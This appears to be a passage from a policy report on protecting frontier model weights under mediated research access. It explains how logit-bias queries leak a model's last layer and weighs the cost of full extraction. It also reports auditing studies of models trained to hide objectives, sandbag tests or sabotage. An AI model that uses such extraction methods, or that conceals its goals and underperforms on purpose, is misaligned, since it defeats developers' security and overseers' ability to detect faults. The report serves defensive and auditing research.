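OpenAI confirmed that all five hidden sizes were correct and asked the team not to publish the two for GPT-3.5. To protect the weights, the team recovered the full layer only for ada and babbage and later deleted the data.

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) independently found the same leak in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* and estimated the hidden size of gpt-3.5-turbo at about 4,096. OpenAI had asked the first team to withhold this kind of figure.

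### Why outputs reveal the last layer

A language model computes scores for tens of thousands of possible next tokens from a much smaller set of activations. The largest of Meta's first LLaMA models, for example, computes 32,000 scores from 8,192 activations.

A toy model with two final activations, x and y, and a five-word vocabulary shows why this matters. The table gives the model's last-layer weights and its scores for three prompts.

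| Word | Weight on x | Weight on y | Prompt 1 (x = 3, y = 1) | Prompt 2 (x = 1, y = 2) | Prompt 3 (x = 4, y = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| dog | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| rain | 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| snow | 2 | −1 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| sun | −1 | 2 | −1 | 3 | 2 |

Suppose a customer sees only the scores. The scores for prompt 3 are the sum of those for prompts 1 and 2. Any other prompt would also give some mixture of the first two columns, such as twice the first minus half the second, so the hidden size must be two.

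Each set of five scores is a point in five-dimensional space, but all the points lie on one plane, which the last layer's weights determine. Someone who has seen enough outputs can therefore work out both the hidden size and the space that the last layer spans.

The same reasoning works for ada, with 1,024 dimensions instead of two, though rounding can make the count slightly inaccurate. Carlini and colleagues also tested six open models and found the hidden size to within one for five of them. For the sixth, the smallest version of GPT-2, they got 757 instead of 768 because at normal precision the model barely uses the other 11 dimensions.

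OpenAI's interface gave log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but it also let customers raise or lower the scores of tokens they chose. This feature, called logit bias, has ordinary uses such as keeping a model's answers in a fixed format. Together, the two features let customers work out the scores for the whole vocabulary. This is the same problem that the composition attacks on RAND's design A, described earlier, exposed.

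### What providers changed, and what still leaks

According to the team's blog post, also titled *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), the researchers notified the affected companies in December 2023. Google changed its interface after the standard 90-day waiting period, and OpenAI followed on March 3, 2024. Both restricted requests that combine logit bias with log-probabilities. Anthropic had never offered logit bias, so its service was not vulnerable to this attack.

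The restriction does not rule out the attack, but Carlini and colleagues estimate that it makes the attack about ten times more expensive. They also considered stronger defences, each with a drawback. Removing logit bias entirely would take a useful feature away from customers, adding noise to the scores would make the answers worse, and attackers could learn to avoid detection if the provider watched for suspicious requests.

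Many services still return log-probabilities. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) tested the models on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. Of the 710 endpoints that responded, 164 returned log-probabilities, usually for 5 to 20 tokens at a time.

Zhang, Rando and colleagues showed in *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs* that 20 log-probabilities from a single request can reveal the number format in which a model computes its scores. They found that OpenAI had moved from a 32-bit format in GPT-4 to a 16-bit one in GPT-4o.

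An interface that returns only the chosen token can still leak information if customers can use logit bias. Chen and Gong (2026), in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, showed that rounding errors can then reveal the scores' absolute values, which even a full list of probabilities does not contain. They used this to recover the last layer of a small model with 512 tokens and a hidden size of 64. Their simple remedy is to subtract the highest score from all the scores before applying the bias.

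### What stayed secret

Carlini and colleagues could not determine the last layer's exact weights. In the toy model, doubling x and halving every weight on x would leave the scores unchanged, so no customer could tell the two models apart. The same is true of many other ways of mixing x and y. The team proved that nobody can resolve this ambiguity from the outputs alone, and had to allow for it when comparing its results with the real weights.

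*Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) describes a way to narrow the ambiguity. Most models rescale their final activations to a fixed length, which confines the scores to a stretched sphere within the space that the last layer spans. Finding the stretched sphere's exact shape would reveal more about the weights. The researchers did this for a model with 1 million parameters and a hidden size of 64. But the computing time grows with the sixth power of the hidden size, so a model with a hidden size of 4,096 would take about 69 billion times as long.

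The rest of the model also stayed secret. The last layer of the largest LLaMA model has 262 million weights, about 0.4 percent of the total. The argument about planes works only because the last layer just multiplies and adds. Earlier layers contain nonlinear steps, and one such step is enough to defeat the attack, according to the blog post. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to reach a second layer, and no immediate practical consequences of knowing the last one.

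### How much output a full theft would need

The experts RAND consulted disagreed about whether anyone could infer a whole model's weights from its answers, with views ranging from "very easy" to "obviously infeasible". In the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Nevo said the strongest argument against the possibility is that nobody can infer 10 trillion bits of weights from a billion bits of answers. The same argument underlies output limits.

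The attack on ada is consistent with this limit. Ada has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, and its last layer has about 51 million weights. The team's best method obtained four scores per request, so it would need about 13 million requests to collect as many scores as there are weights. The paper reports fewer than 20 million requests.

Extracting all 175 billion weights of a model the size of GPT-3 would require about 44 billion requests at the same rate. At about $20 per million requests, the price implied by the estimate for gpt-3.5-turbo-1106, this would cost roughly $900,000. A provider would probably notice so many requests, but the cost is small compared with that of training a leading model. The greater obstacle is that no one has published a way to work out the weights of a large model's deeper layers from its answers.

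In reply to the information argument, Nevo says a thief may not need the whole model. Keeping only a quarter of the bits per weight and one expert out of eight, as described earlier, would reduce 10 trillion bits to about 310 billion. A thief who wants the model for one narrow task might need even less.

Nevo estimated that ChatGPT produced at least 100 billion bits of text a day in 2024. An attacker who received a tenth of this would need about 1,000 days to collect 10 trillion bits, but only about a month to collect 310 billion. The one-month estimate assumes that the attacker could infer the smaller version of the weights directly, without first recovering the full weights. Nevo acknowledged that taking such a large share of the traffic unnoticed would be hard. However, someone inside the company's network might be able to send requests faster and with less monitoring, which is a concern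 for research interfaces.

Nevo compares the problem to the authentication codes of second-generation mobile phones. Each SIM card proved its identity by combining a secret key with a random number from the network and returning the result. Cryptographers had designed the calculation so that the results would not reveal the key, but researchers found a way to recover it from 50,000 to 70,000 results. Manufacturers then made cards that stopped working after too many requests, but a few years later researchers could recover the key from only eight results.

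Nevo expects neural networks to hide their weights less well than the phone codes hid their keys, because nobody designs networks for that purpose. But a phone key is so small that eight answers can carry enough information to reveal it, while no method could recover terabytes of weights from so few. Nevo accepted this difference when Rodriguez raised it.

The comparison is more useful as a warning that a problem that looks unsolved may have an easy solution nobody has found yet. Developers should therefore not set a limit just below the number of requests the best known attack needs. An output limit based on the size of the weights would still work if someone found a better attack.

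### Why research interfaces are more exposed

Research interfaces can return much more than OpenAI's public interface did. Carlini and colleagues began with a hypothetical service that returned every token's score, and treated it as an exercise because they knew of no commercial service that did so. But RAND's design A allows its basic function to return these scores, called logits. A researcher using it could find the hidden size and the space that the last layer spans without logit bias.

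Activations reveal more. A researcher who receives the final activations for one token can count them to find the hidden size. They can also resolve the ambiguity in the last layer. In the toy model, knowing x and y for the first two prompts gives two equations for the weights a and b of "snow", 3a + b = 5 and a + 2b = 0. The only solution is a = 2 and b = −1, which are the exact weights.

A developer might reasonably accept the loss of this one layer, especially when the users are its own staff. An output limit would also slow the extraction. At two bytes per weight, the last layer of the largest LLaMA model takes up 524 MB, which would take about 31 months to extract at the 17 MB monthly share calculated earlier. A more important question is whether gradients and activations also expose the deeper layers.

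#### What gradients reveal

The theory of learning a network from its gradients goes back to *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018). The paper studied gradients with respect to the input, which RAND's design A would return to researchers. In a linear model, these gradients are the weights, so a single request reveals the whole model.

They also proved that, under mild conditions, an attacker can recover an equivalent of a network with one hidden layer of h units from roughly h log h requests. The result applies to networks that use ReLU, a common nonlinear step that replaces negative numbers with zero. Using outputs alone would take about d times as many requests, where d is the number of inputs.

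But each gradient contains d numbers, while each output in this setting is a single number, so the total amount of data is similar apart from the logarithm. A limit on the number of requests to a research interface would therefore protect much less when the interface returns gradients than when it returns outputs, while a limit on bytes would protect about equally in both cases.

Milli and colleagues also trained copies of image classifiers to match the originals' gradients as well as their outputs. For a small network that recognized handwritten digits, a copy reached 95 percent accuracy after 10 requests with gradients, compared with 1,000 without. Copying two larger networks took about a tenth as many requests with gradients as without. Averaging the gradients over slightly altered images made almost no difference, so a developer should not assume that blurring gradients makes them safe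 to release.

The theorem does not cover transformers, which have many more layers and different components, but it suggests that reviewers should test design A's backward-pass function against attempts to recover weights before certifying it.

#### What chosen inputs reveal

In *Provably Learning Attention with Queries*, Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues (2026) proved that an attacker can recover the exact weights of a simple model with one attention head from its outputs. Attention is the part of a transformer that combines information from different tokens. The number of requests needed grows with the square of the model's width, and the attacker can still recover the weights approximately when the outputs contain small errors.

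Earlier methods of exact recovery assume an attacker who can choose any numbers as input. Customers of a public service can send only tokens, not embeddings, and Carlini and colleagues name this as one reason why those methods fail on commercial models. Design A's first fine-tuning function would remove this obstacle, since it accepts embeddings from the researcher. The other obstacles would remain, including the model's size, its more complicated structure and the limited precision of its outputs.

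Real transformers have many attention heads, and Bhattamishra and colleagues proved that in such models different weights can produce exactly the same outputs. The original weights therefore cannot be identified from the outputs without further assumptions. This alone offers little protection, because a thief could use any weights that produce the same outputs.

None of these results recovers the inner layers of a full-size language model. A developer can't treat that as proof of safety, particularly since most of this research assumes an attacker with no access to activations.

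### Imitating a model without its weights

An attacker may want a model's abilities rather than its weights. Carlini and colleagues distinguish attacks that aim to match a model on every possible input from attacks that aim only for similar performance on some kind of task. Distillation is the second kind. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, 2025) includes it among the ways to extract a model's abilities through a public interface.

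*JudgeStealer* (2026) describes an attack called Model Leeching, in which the attacker collects ChatGPT's answers to questions about one task and uses them to train RoBERTa-Large, a much smaller model. The trained model can imitate ChatGPT on that task, even though it has none of ChatGPT's weights and a completely different structure.

Researchers have also developed some theory of imitation. *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024) studied how to copy a family of simple language models from their answers. In *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) extended this work to a pattern observed in modern models. In a table of a model's log-probabilities after many different texts, a few columns are approximately enough to build the rest, much as in the toy model. They proved that an efficient algorithm can learn any model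 with this property by requesting its scores. The algorithm learns to behave like the original but does not recover the original's weights.

Experts differ on how much imitation matters. Carlini and colleagues wrote in their 2024 blog post that stealing or distilling a model would generally not be cheaper than training one's own. Nevo was more concerned, and told Rodriguez and Harris that many open models were already distilled from closed ones and that student models are sometimes more robust than their teachers.

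Keeping a model's weights on the server doesn't by itself stop users of a research interface from imitating the model, and an output limit helps only against broad copying. The 17 MB monthly share would hold nearly 3 million words of plain text, enough for the 1,912 sample conversations that Dennis and colleagues used to teach a model travel booking, even if each ran to 1,500 words. To stop a researcher from collecting training data to imitate the model on a narrow task, a developer would have to monitor what the researcher asks and restrict how they can use the answers.

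## An experiment with auditors who had different levels of access

One way to find out what access an auditor needs is to hide something in a model and see which auditors can find it, a test Anthropic calls an auditing game. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, then asked four teams to discover it. Three succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a later comparison of auditing tools.

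### The hidden objective

The model was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 whose objective was to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly. (A reward model is an AI model that scores another model's answers during training.) *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes its training. The model first learned from made-up documents about an invented Oxford University study, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes, while others were dangerous, such as a dislike of advising people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the 52 preferences and to conceal that it was doing so.

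An auditor could easily notice chocolate in an odd recipe. To win, they had to discover why the model put it there.

Besides talking to the model, the teams could make it write the user's next message, which may reveal things it has learned to hide when it answers as an assistant. They could also study its activations with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a tool that breaks an activation down into recognizable features. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, write that teams identified the objective by inspecting these features. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that earlier success "crucially relied on training data access". Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reconciles the two accounts. It reports that the interpretability tools worked by helping auditors trace the odd behaviour back to the documents that caused it.

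A mediated interface could supply all of this evidence.

| Evidence | What the interface would need |
|---|---|
| The model's answers | Ordinary chat |
| Messages the model writes as the user | Control over the exact format of the prompt |
| Features in the activations | An SAE running on the server |
| Documents that taught the objective | A search tool for the training data |

Examining the training data does not involve the weights. A team that has both may succeed because of the data, so its success is weak evidence that it needed the weights.

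Four teams is also a very small sample. Three successes out of four are consistent with a true success rate from about 19 to 99 percent. If one of the four teams failed at random, it would be the team with the least access one time in four. The game also used only one model, whose objective came from documents that a search could find, while a real model might develop a bad objective without such documents. And the study did not compare raw weights with a well-equipped mediated interface.

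### Replaying the game with AI agents

People can't replay a game once they know the answer, and expert auditors are scarce and differ in skill. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* therefore gave the task to AI agents, which can start each game without knowing the answer. A single agent won 13 percent of the time, and combining the findings of many agents raised this to 42 percent. Interpretability tools and a search of the training data were key to winning.

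The agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one trained without the invented documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the SAE may have been a complicated way of searching the training data.

They then tested a tool meant to work without the training data, the natural language autoencoder (NLA). One copy of the model learns to describe an activation in words, and a second copy learns to reconstruct the activation from the description. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction. Anthropic reports that agents without access to the training data found the objective 12 to 15 percent of the time with an NLA and less than 3 percent of the time without one, even if they had other interpretability tools.

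Internals helped most clearly in this case, although the agents still failed at least 85 percent of the time. The advantage disappeared when agents could search the data from the model's first stage of training. They often searched for "reward model" and found the invented study almost immediately, so the NLA added nothing.

A remote service could run an NLA within a strict output limit. Each description is about 500 tokens, or roughly 2 KB of text, while one layer's activations for one token took up 33 KB in the 126-layer example. The monthly share of 17 MB would hold about 8,500 descriptions.

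Building an NLA remotely is harder because it starts from copies of the model. For a model with 27 billion weights, the main training stage took a day and a half on 16 GPUs. If the model is secret, its developer would have to train the NLA or offer a training service that also handles activations. The choice of layer also matters. An NLA for a later layer often mentioned the model's individual biases but not reward models, so an auditor limited to that layer would have missed the cause.

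NLA outputs also contain made-up details. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) extended the method to combine several layers and produce fewer false claims. They also found that training an NLA for longer can make it worse at some auditing tasks.

### AuditBench

AuditBench tests many models instead of one. Sheshadri and colleagues gave each version of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They taught each behaviour in two ways, through example conversations or through documents describing it, and used two methods to train the models not to confess. This produced 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

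An AI agent then investigated each model and submitted up to ten guesses, and won if any was right. The agent could always chat with the model, and in most tests it also had one extra tool. The researchers ran each combination of model and tools 16 times.

| Tools added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
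| Writing as the user, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Choosing the start of the model's answer, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three methods without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Changing activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The best tools required the auditor to control the exact text the model receives, including the markers that separate the user's words from the model's. A chat window doesn't allow this, but the tools didn't use the model's internals, so a developer can support them without exposing weights or activations.

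Tools that used model internals helped agents with the easiest models, which were trained on documents and had the weaker training against confession. The average success rate on these models rose from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. On models trained on conversations, also with the weaker training against confession, the rate stayed at about 34 percent. On models with the stronger training against confession, agents with these tools did 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points worse than agents with chat alone.

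Some results differed widely from the averages. In one group of models, the agent found a hidden opposition to AI regulation in only 1 of 16 attempts with chat. It succeeded in 8 attempts with an SAE and in 14 with an activation oracle, which is a language model trained to answer questions about activations. With two of the helper-based tools, it succeeded in 15 without using internals. For a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, none of the tools that used internals helped, but the agent found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts by making the model write as the user.

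A tool can also mislead the agent. Models altered to be more honest often reported faults they did not have, and the agents wasted time investigating these false reports. SAE and oracle outputs were too long and noisy to use directly, so Sheshadri and colleagues developed several stages of filtering and tested them on 12 of the models. A remote service would therefore need either to provide good tools or to give researchers enough freedom to develop their own.

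The agents in AuditBench received only the output of their tools and never handled the weights, so the benchmark already compares conversation with a form of mediated access.

### How far the results apply to other models

How well a tool works can depend on how researchers planted the behaviour. Szablewski and colleagues made 61 small models with three harmless quirks, using seven training methods, and adjusted the training so that each quirk appeared about equally often whatever the method. They then trained more models on the first set's answers. Activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1 percent of the time in the original models, but only 16.3 percent of the time in those trained on their answers.

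The strongest results generally came from comparing a model's activations with those of a reference model, such as the same model before the quirk was added. To support this, a remote service would have to host both models and subtract the activations on the server. Szablewski and colleagues point out that many leading models have no natural reference model, which would limit this approach even for an auditor with raw weights.

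*How to train your model organism* (2026) examined 163 models with planted biases, including race and gender bias. It reports a correlation of 0.79 between how often a model stated its bias and how often an auditing agent found it without using the model's internals. This suggests that conversation works much less well on a model that does not state its bias.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, studied behaviour that nobody had planted. In one example, Gemma-3-27B was wrong in 26 of 30 attempts about the range of numbers a short program could produce. When the researchers renamed "max" and "min" in the program to "a" and "b", it was wrong in only 1 of 30.

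An AI agent read the original conversation and predicted whether such a change would affect the model's behaviour. Activation oracles, NLAs and SAEs did not improve its predictions for either of the two main models tested. The NLA's descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but when that part of the prompt did cause the behaviour, the descriptions stated this only 0.6 percent of the time.

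The agent could read activations but not change them, because changing them could have come close to revealing the answer. The experiment therefore did not test activation patching, which NDIF supports. And in a real audit, someone with only a chat interface could edit the prompt and see what happened.

### Audits with the weights and audits without them

Auditors who have a model's weights can still fail to classify it correctly. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes a game run by the UK AI Security Institute and its partners. A team of three or four people received the raw weights of five models, two of which sandbagged, meaning they deliberately did worse on tests than they could. In the first phase, the team could read transcripts, try different prompts and study activations, but could not train the models or use gradients. After 160 person-hours, it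 had classified one of the five models correctly.

The team then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. Fine-tuning a model on a single correct answer was the most useful method. This raised one sandbagging model's scores so much that the team went from 25 to 96 percent confident it was sandbagging. But the team classified only two of the five models correctly, partly because it ran out of time to try this method on every model and task.

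The second phase added time as well as training, so the improvement may not be due to training alone. A service like Tinker could carry out this kind of fine-tuning, and one like NDIF could run the classifiers the team used on activations. The rules also prevented the team from working out which public models the five came from, which raw weights could make easier. Taylor and colleagues therefore did not test everything an auditor might do with a copy.

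In contrast, *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a successful audit based on behaviour alone. Three of five models had learned to sabotage Anthropic's work. An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts, and a human auditor used them to classify all five models correctly within two hours. The agent's own reports and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs.

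But Treutlein and colleagues had not trained the saboteurs to hide, and some stated their intentions in their written reasoning. An auditor who could see only the final answers would have had less evidence.

### An experiment that would settle the question

These studies mostly compare auditing a model through conversation with auditing it using tools that draw on its internals. To find out what access to raw weights adds, researchers could randomly assign auditors to three groups and give each group the same audit.

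| Group | What it could do |
|---|---|
| Raw weights | Run any code on its own copy of the model |
| Remote internals service | Read and change activations and train a LoRA on the server, without reading the weights |
| Conversation only | Chat, choose how answers begin and control the prompt format |

All groups should have the same time and computing budget, and the two groups with access to model internals should start with the same tools. Otherwise, the group with raw weights might do better only because it had better software. Half of each group should also be able to search the training data, so that the researchers can measure the effect of that access separately. Some models should have no hidden behaviour, so that the researchers can count false alarms, and the models should be trained with several different methods.

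The experiment would need about 55 audits per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 50 and 75 percent. It would need about 310 per group to show that auditors using the remote service have a success rate at most 10 percentage points lower than auditors with raw weights, if both groups really succeed half the time. These numbers assume independent audits, so the researchers could not reach them by repeating the test on one model. AI agents could run most of the audits, and a smaller number of human teams could check whether people get similar results.

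The researchers should also record every operation that the raw-weights group performs. Whenever that group finds something the others miss, the researchers could check whether the remote service would have allowed the same steps. If it would have, the service may only need better tools or instructions. If not, the developer would know which operation is missing and could judge whether it is safe to add.

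## The EU Code of Practice and access for outside evaluators

In the experiments above, researchers chose what each auditor could see. For a commercial model, the developer decides, and has reasons to limit access. Under the EU's *Code of Practice* (2025) for general-purpose AI, developers should restrict how people and software reach a model's weights, but also give evaluators enough access to test the model properly, which can include access to its activations and gradients.

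### The Code's legal standing

The EU AI Act, passed in 2024, sets obligations for companies that provide general-purpose AI models, with stricter ones for the most advanced models. Independent experts wrote the Code of Practice as a voluntary way to show compliance. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* states that the Commission and the AI Board have confirmed the Code as adequate for this purpose. Companies can also show compliance in other ways, and following the Code does not conclusively prove it.

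The European Commission lists 21 signatories to the Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the rules discussed here. Meta is not on the list. Signatories may withdraw at any time, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*, and the Commission's AI Office will review the Code at least every two years.

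The AI Office began enforcing the Act's rules for these models on August 2, 2026 (European Commission, 2026). It can demand documents, obtain access to models and order companies to reduce risks, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission (2025) said it would focus on whether signatories follow the Code, so the Code's details matter even though signing is voluntary.

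The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). On September 11, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). But the office has few people for technical work. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

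### Rules for reaching the weights

Appendix 4.3 of the Code covers "interface-access" to unreleased weights, meaning weights the public can't download, so the rules still apply after a company starts selling access to a model. They have four objectives, each with a suggested measure.

| Objective | Measure in the Code |
|---|---|
| Prevent unnecessary access | Authorize only the people and software that need access, enforce this with multi-factor authentication, and check it at least every six months |
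| Reduce vulnerabilities and data leaks | Have a security team thoroughly review all software interfaces that can reach the weights, and/or review their code automatically |
| Reduce the risk of exfiltration | Harden these interfaces, for example by limiting the rate of output |
| Reduce the risk from insiders and hijacked accounts | Limit how many people have "non-hardened interface-access" |

The Code's glossary does not define "hardened". In context, non-hardened access probably includes the ordinary workflow, in which a researcher's own script loads the weights.

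The Code doesn't specify an output rate or how many people may keep such access. A company that reduced the number of people from 500 to 400 could claim to have limited that access. RAND's SL3 is stricter because it removes direct read access for all staff.

The rule on software review is also looser than the one in RAND's design A. A company can rely on automated review alone if that review is at least as strict as the strongest automated review it uses for other sensitive code. Researchers who write new scripts every day would find this much easier than waiting for a security team. But an automated check might approve code like RAND's example, a function that reads one weight at a time.

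In one respect the Code goes beyond SL3. Appendix 4.2 lists confidential computing "as appropriate", while RAND does not introduce it until SL4.

Companies have considerable freedom in how they apply these requirements. Each signatory decides which attackers its security should stop, but these must include insiders, whether people or AI models, and outside groups roughly comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. A company may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. In a report to the AI Office, it must justify any such replacement and explain how far its security follows relevant guidance, such as RAND's study.

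The Code's security rules do not apply to a model if the public can download a more capable one. This is reasonable, since a thief would gain little from stealing the weaker model. A company may therefore stop applying the rules to a secret model once a more capable open model is released.

### What evaluators should receive

Under Appendix 3.4, evaluation teams should get "adequate access" to the model. Where appropriate, this access includes activations, gradients, logits and the model's written reasoning. It also includes access to the version with the fewest safety measures, such as a "helpful-only" model that has not learned to refuse dangerous requests.

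Teams should also receive relevant training data, earlier test results, computing power and engineering support. The training data could be as valuable as access to the model's internals, given how much it helped auditors find the hidden objective in Anthropic's experiment. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations.

Under Appendix 3.5, independent outside evaluators should receive the same resources, subject to the Code's rule on background checks. A company can skip outside evaluation if the model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already passed assessment. It can also do so if it searches early for qualified evaluators (the Code's example is a public call open for 20 business days) but fails to appoint any. The company must then account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable.

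The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that outside testing should continue after a model's release. Under the code, companies should give enough independent evaluators free access to their most advanced models, including versions with minimal safeguards. Companies can provide access through an API, an on-site installation or dedicated hardware. They also agree not to retaliate against evaluators who test in good faith and follow certain rules.

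### One interface for both demands

A mediated interface could satisfy much of both appendices. Evaluators would log in to a service that the security team had reviewed and that limited its output. They would not add to the number of people with non-hardened access, because they would never reach the weights directly.

| What evaluators need | What the server could do | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
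| Logits | Return scores only for the tokens a test needs | Enough full sets of scores reveal the model's hidden size and part of its last layer |
| Activations | Train classifiers and run activation patching, then return the results | Evaluators can't freely browse the raw data |
| Gradients | Use them to search for a prompt that defeats the safeguards, and return only the prompt | Evaluators need a new function for each new kind of search |
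| Fine-tuning | Train a LoRA and let evaluators question the resulting model | A LoRA may fail to bring out abilities that full fine-tuning would |
| A model that does not refuse | Host it behind the same interface | Dangerous answers are short enough to pass any output limit |

The two demands still conflict because twenty business days is only four weeks. If the security team takes two days to review each new function, an evaluator who needs five will spend half the evaluation waiting. A service that accepts arbitrary code under an output limit would avoid this delay, but the 17 MB monthly share calculated earlier would have to last for nearly the whole evaluation. That is enough for about 500 samples, each containing one layer's activations for one token.

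They also conflict over monitoring. A company that sees an evaluator's tests could train the model to pass them, so Appendix 3.5 requires the evaluator's express permission before a company stores or analyses the inputs and outputs of test runs. But a company would also use these records to look for attempts to reconstruct the weights from many harmless-looking requests. An output limit would still work, because the company can count bytes without reading them. For closer monitoring, the company and evaluator could agree on an independent security firm that keeps the records and tells the company only about suspected theft.

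Evaluators using a remote service also have to trust the developer not to change the model between tests, which they would not have to do if they had their own copy. Attestation, the signed record of loaded software described earlier, could help by letting them check which program and version of the weights the server is using.

### How much access is enough

The Code leaves open when access to internals is "appropriate". Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that audits based only on a model's answers are not rigorous enough. In a January 2026 paper that builds on that work, Charnock and colleagues explain that evaluators can try only a tiny fraction of possible prompts, so their results depend heavily on which prompts they choose. They add that such testing has proved unreliable for finding jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and backdoors (harmful behaviours set off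 by a hidden trigger).

Backdoors are hard to find by trying different inputs. If the trigger is a sequence of five tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 100,000⁵, or 10²⁵, possible sequences. No evaluator could try them all, but gradients or activations might narrow the search. An evaluator who sees only the model's answers may also misidentify what caused them.

Casper and colleagues suggested combining technical, physical and legal safeguards, which would not require auditors to take the weights off-site. Evaluators could instead work at the developer's site or use the "de facto white-box" access described earlier. The later auditing experiments only partly support their argument, since tools that used model internals often did no better than well-designed conversations with the model.

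Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels to make "appropriate" more precise. They based the levels on published evaluation reports, earlier research and discussions with experts, and matched them to three standards in the Code's definition of "appropriate".

| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | When it might suit | Standard in the Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Prompts and answers, sometimes with written reasoning or a version that does not refuse | Minimal | A minor update or a low-risk model | Best practice |
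| AL2 | Log-probabilities, some activations and fine-tuning on the evaluator's data | Substantial | A significant jump in abilities | State of the art |
| AL3 | Full access to logits, gradients and activations, including the power to change activations, and fine-tuning with a custom loss | Comprehensive | A step change in abilities, or a release that depends on the results | More innovative methods |

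The information covers training data, the setup in which the model will run, the company's own tests and its safety measures. For example, a company might list the topics it excluded from the training data at AL1, and let evaluators search the data under controlled conditions at AL3.

According to the paper, the main benefits of deeper access are more accurate evaluations, with fewer missed dangers and false alarms, and more reason for governments and the public to trust the results. But deeper access also gives evaluators more ways to reconstruct parts of the model, and they may learn how to defeat its safeguards. The paper does not include an experiment measuring how much accuracy each level of access adds.

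Even if AL1 meets the "best practice" standard, a company would struggle to justify offering only AL1 for a major new model. Appendix 3.2 requires evaluators to use at least state-of-the-art techniques for bringing out a model's abilities. Its examples include fine-tuning, which requires at least AL2 access. A company that offered only AL1 would have to do the fine-tuning itself and let evaluators query the fine-tuned model.

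A server could provide almost everything the paper lists under AL3, even though AL3 sounds like access to the weights. NDIF already lets researchers view and change activations, and Tinker lets them train with a custom loss. Both would need the protections discussed earlier before a company could trust them with a secret model.

### RUSI's framework for secure access

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, May 2026) examines the risks of each kind of access. Its authors work with RUSI, a British defence and security think tank. The framework draws on consultations and three online workshops held between October and December 2025, which together involved 39 experts, including AI company staff, evaluators and security specialists. Google supported the project. The framework does not cover access for government regulators.

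The framework rates how much different kinds of access would contribute to different threats. "High" means that an attack would be much harder without that access. These are some of the ratings:

| Access | Model theft | Bypassing safeguards | Tampering with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking questions and reading outputs | Medium | High | Not applicable |
| Reading internals | High | Medium | Not applicable |
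| Changing internals | Medium | High | High |

Hurel and colleagues describe the ratings as indicative and based on research, reported incidents and expert opinion. They conclude that every kind of access carries some risk, and that permission to change a model's internals carries the highest overall risk.

These categories are too broad for a mediated interface. "Reading internals" covers both activations and weights, although the main route to theft in that category is copying the weights. A service that returned summaries of activations but blocked access to the weights should score lower. "Changing internals" covers both editing the shared model and fine-tuning, which on a service like Tinker changes only the user's own LoRA.

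The framework also recommends that the field adopt shared terms, and offers Charnock and colleagues' levels as one option. But its version of AL3 includes the weights themselves, which are not in the original list of AL3 methods. A developer who agreed to "AL3 access" could reasonably think it had promised a remote service, while the evaluator expected a copy of the weights.

The framework gives the example of LLaMA, a model that Meta gave to approved outside researchers in February 2023. The full weights soon appeared on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network. Approving the recipients did not protect the model once they had copies, whereas a remote service would not have given them a file to leak.

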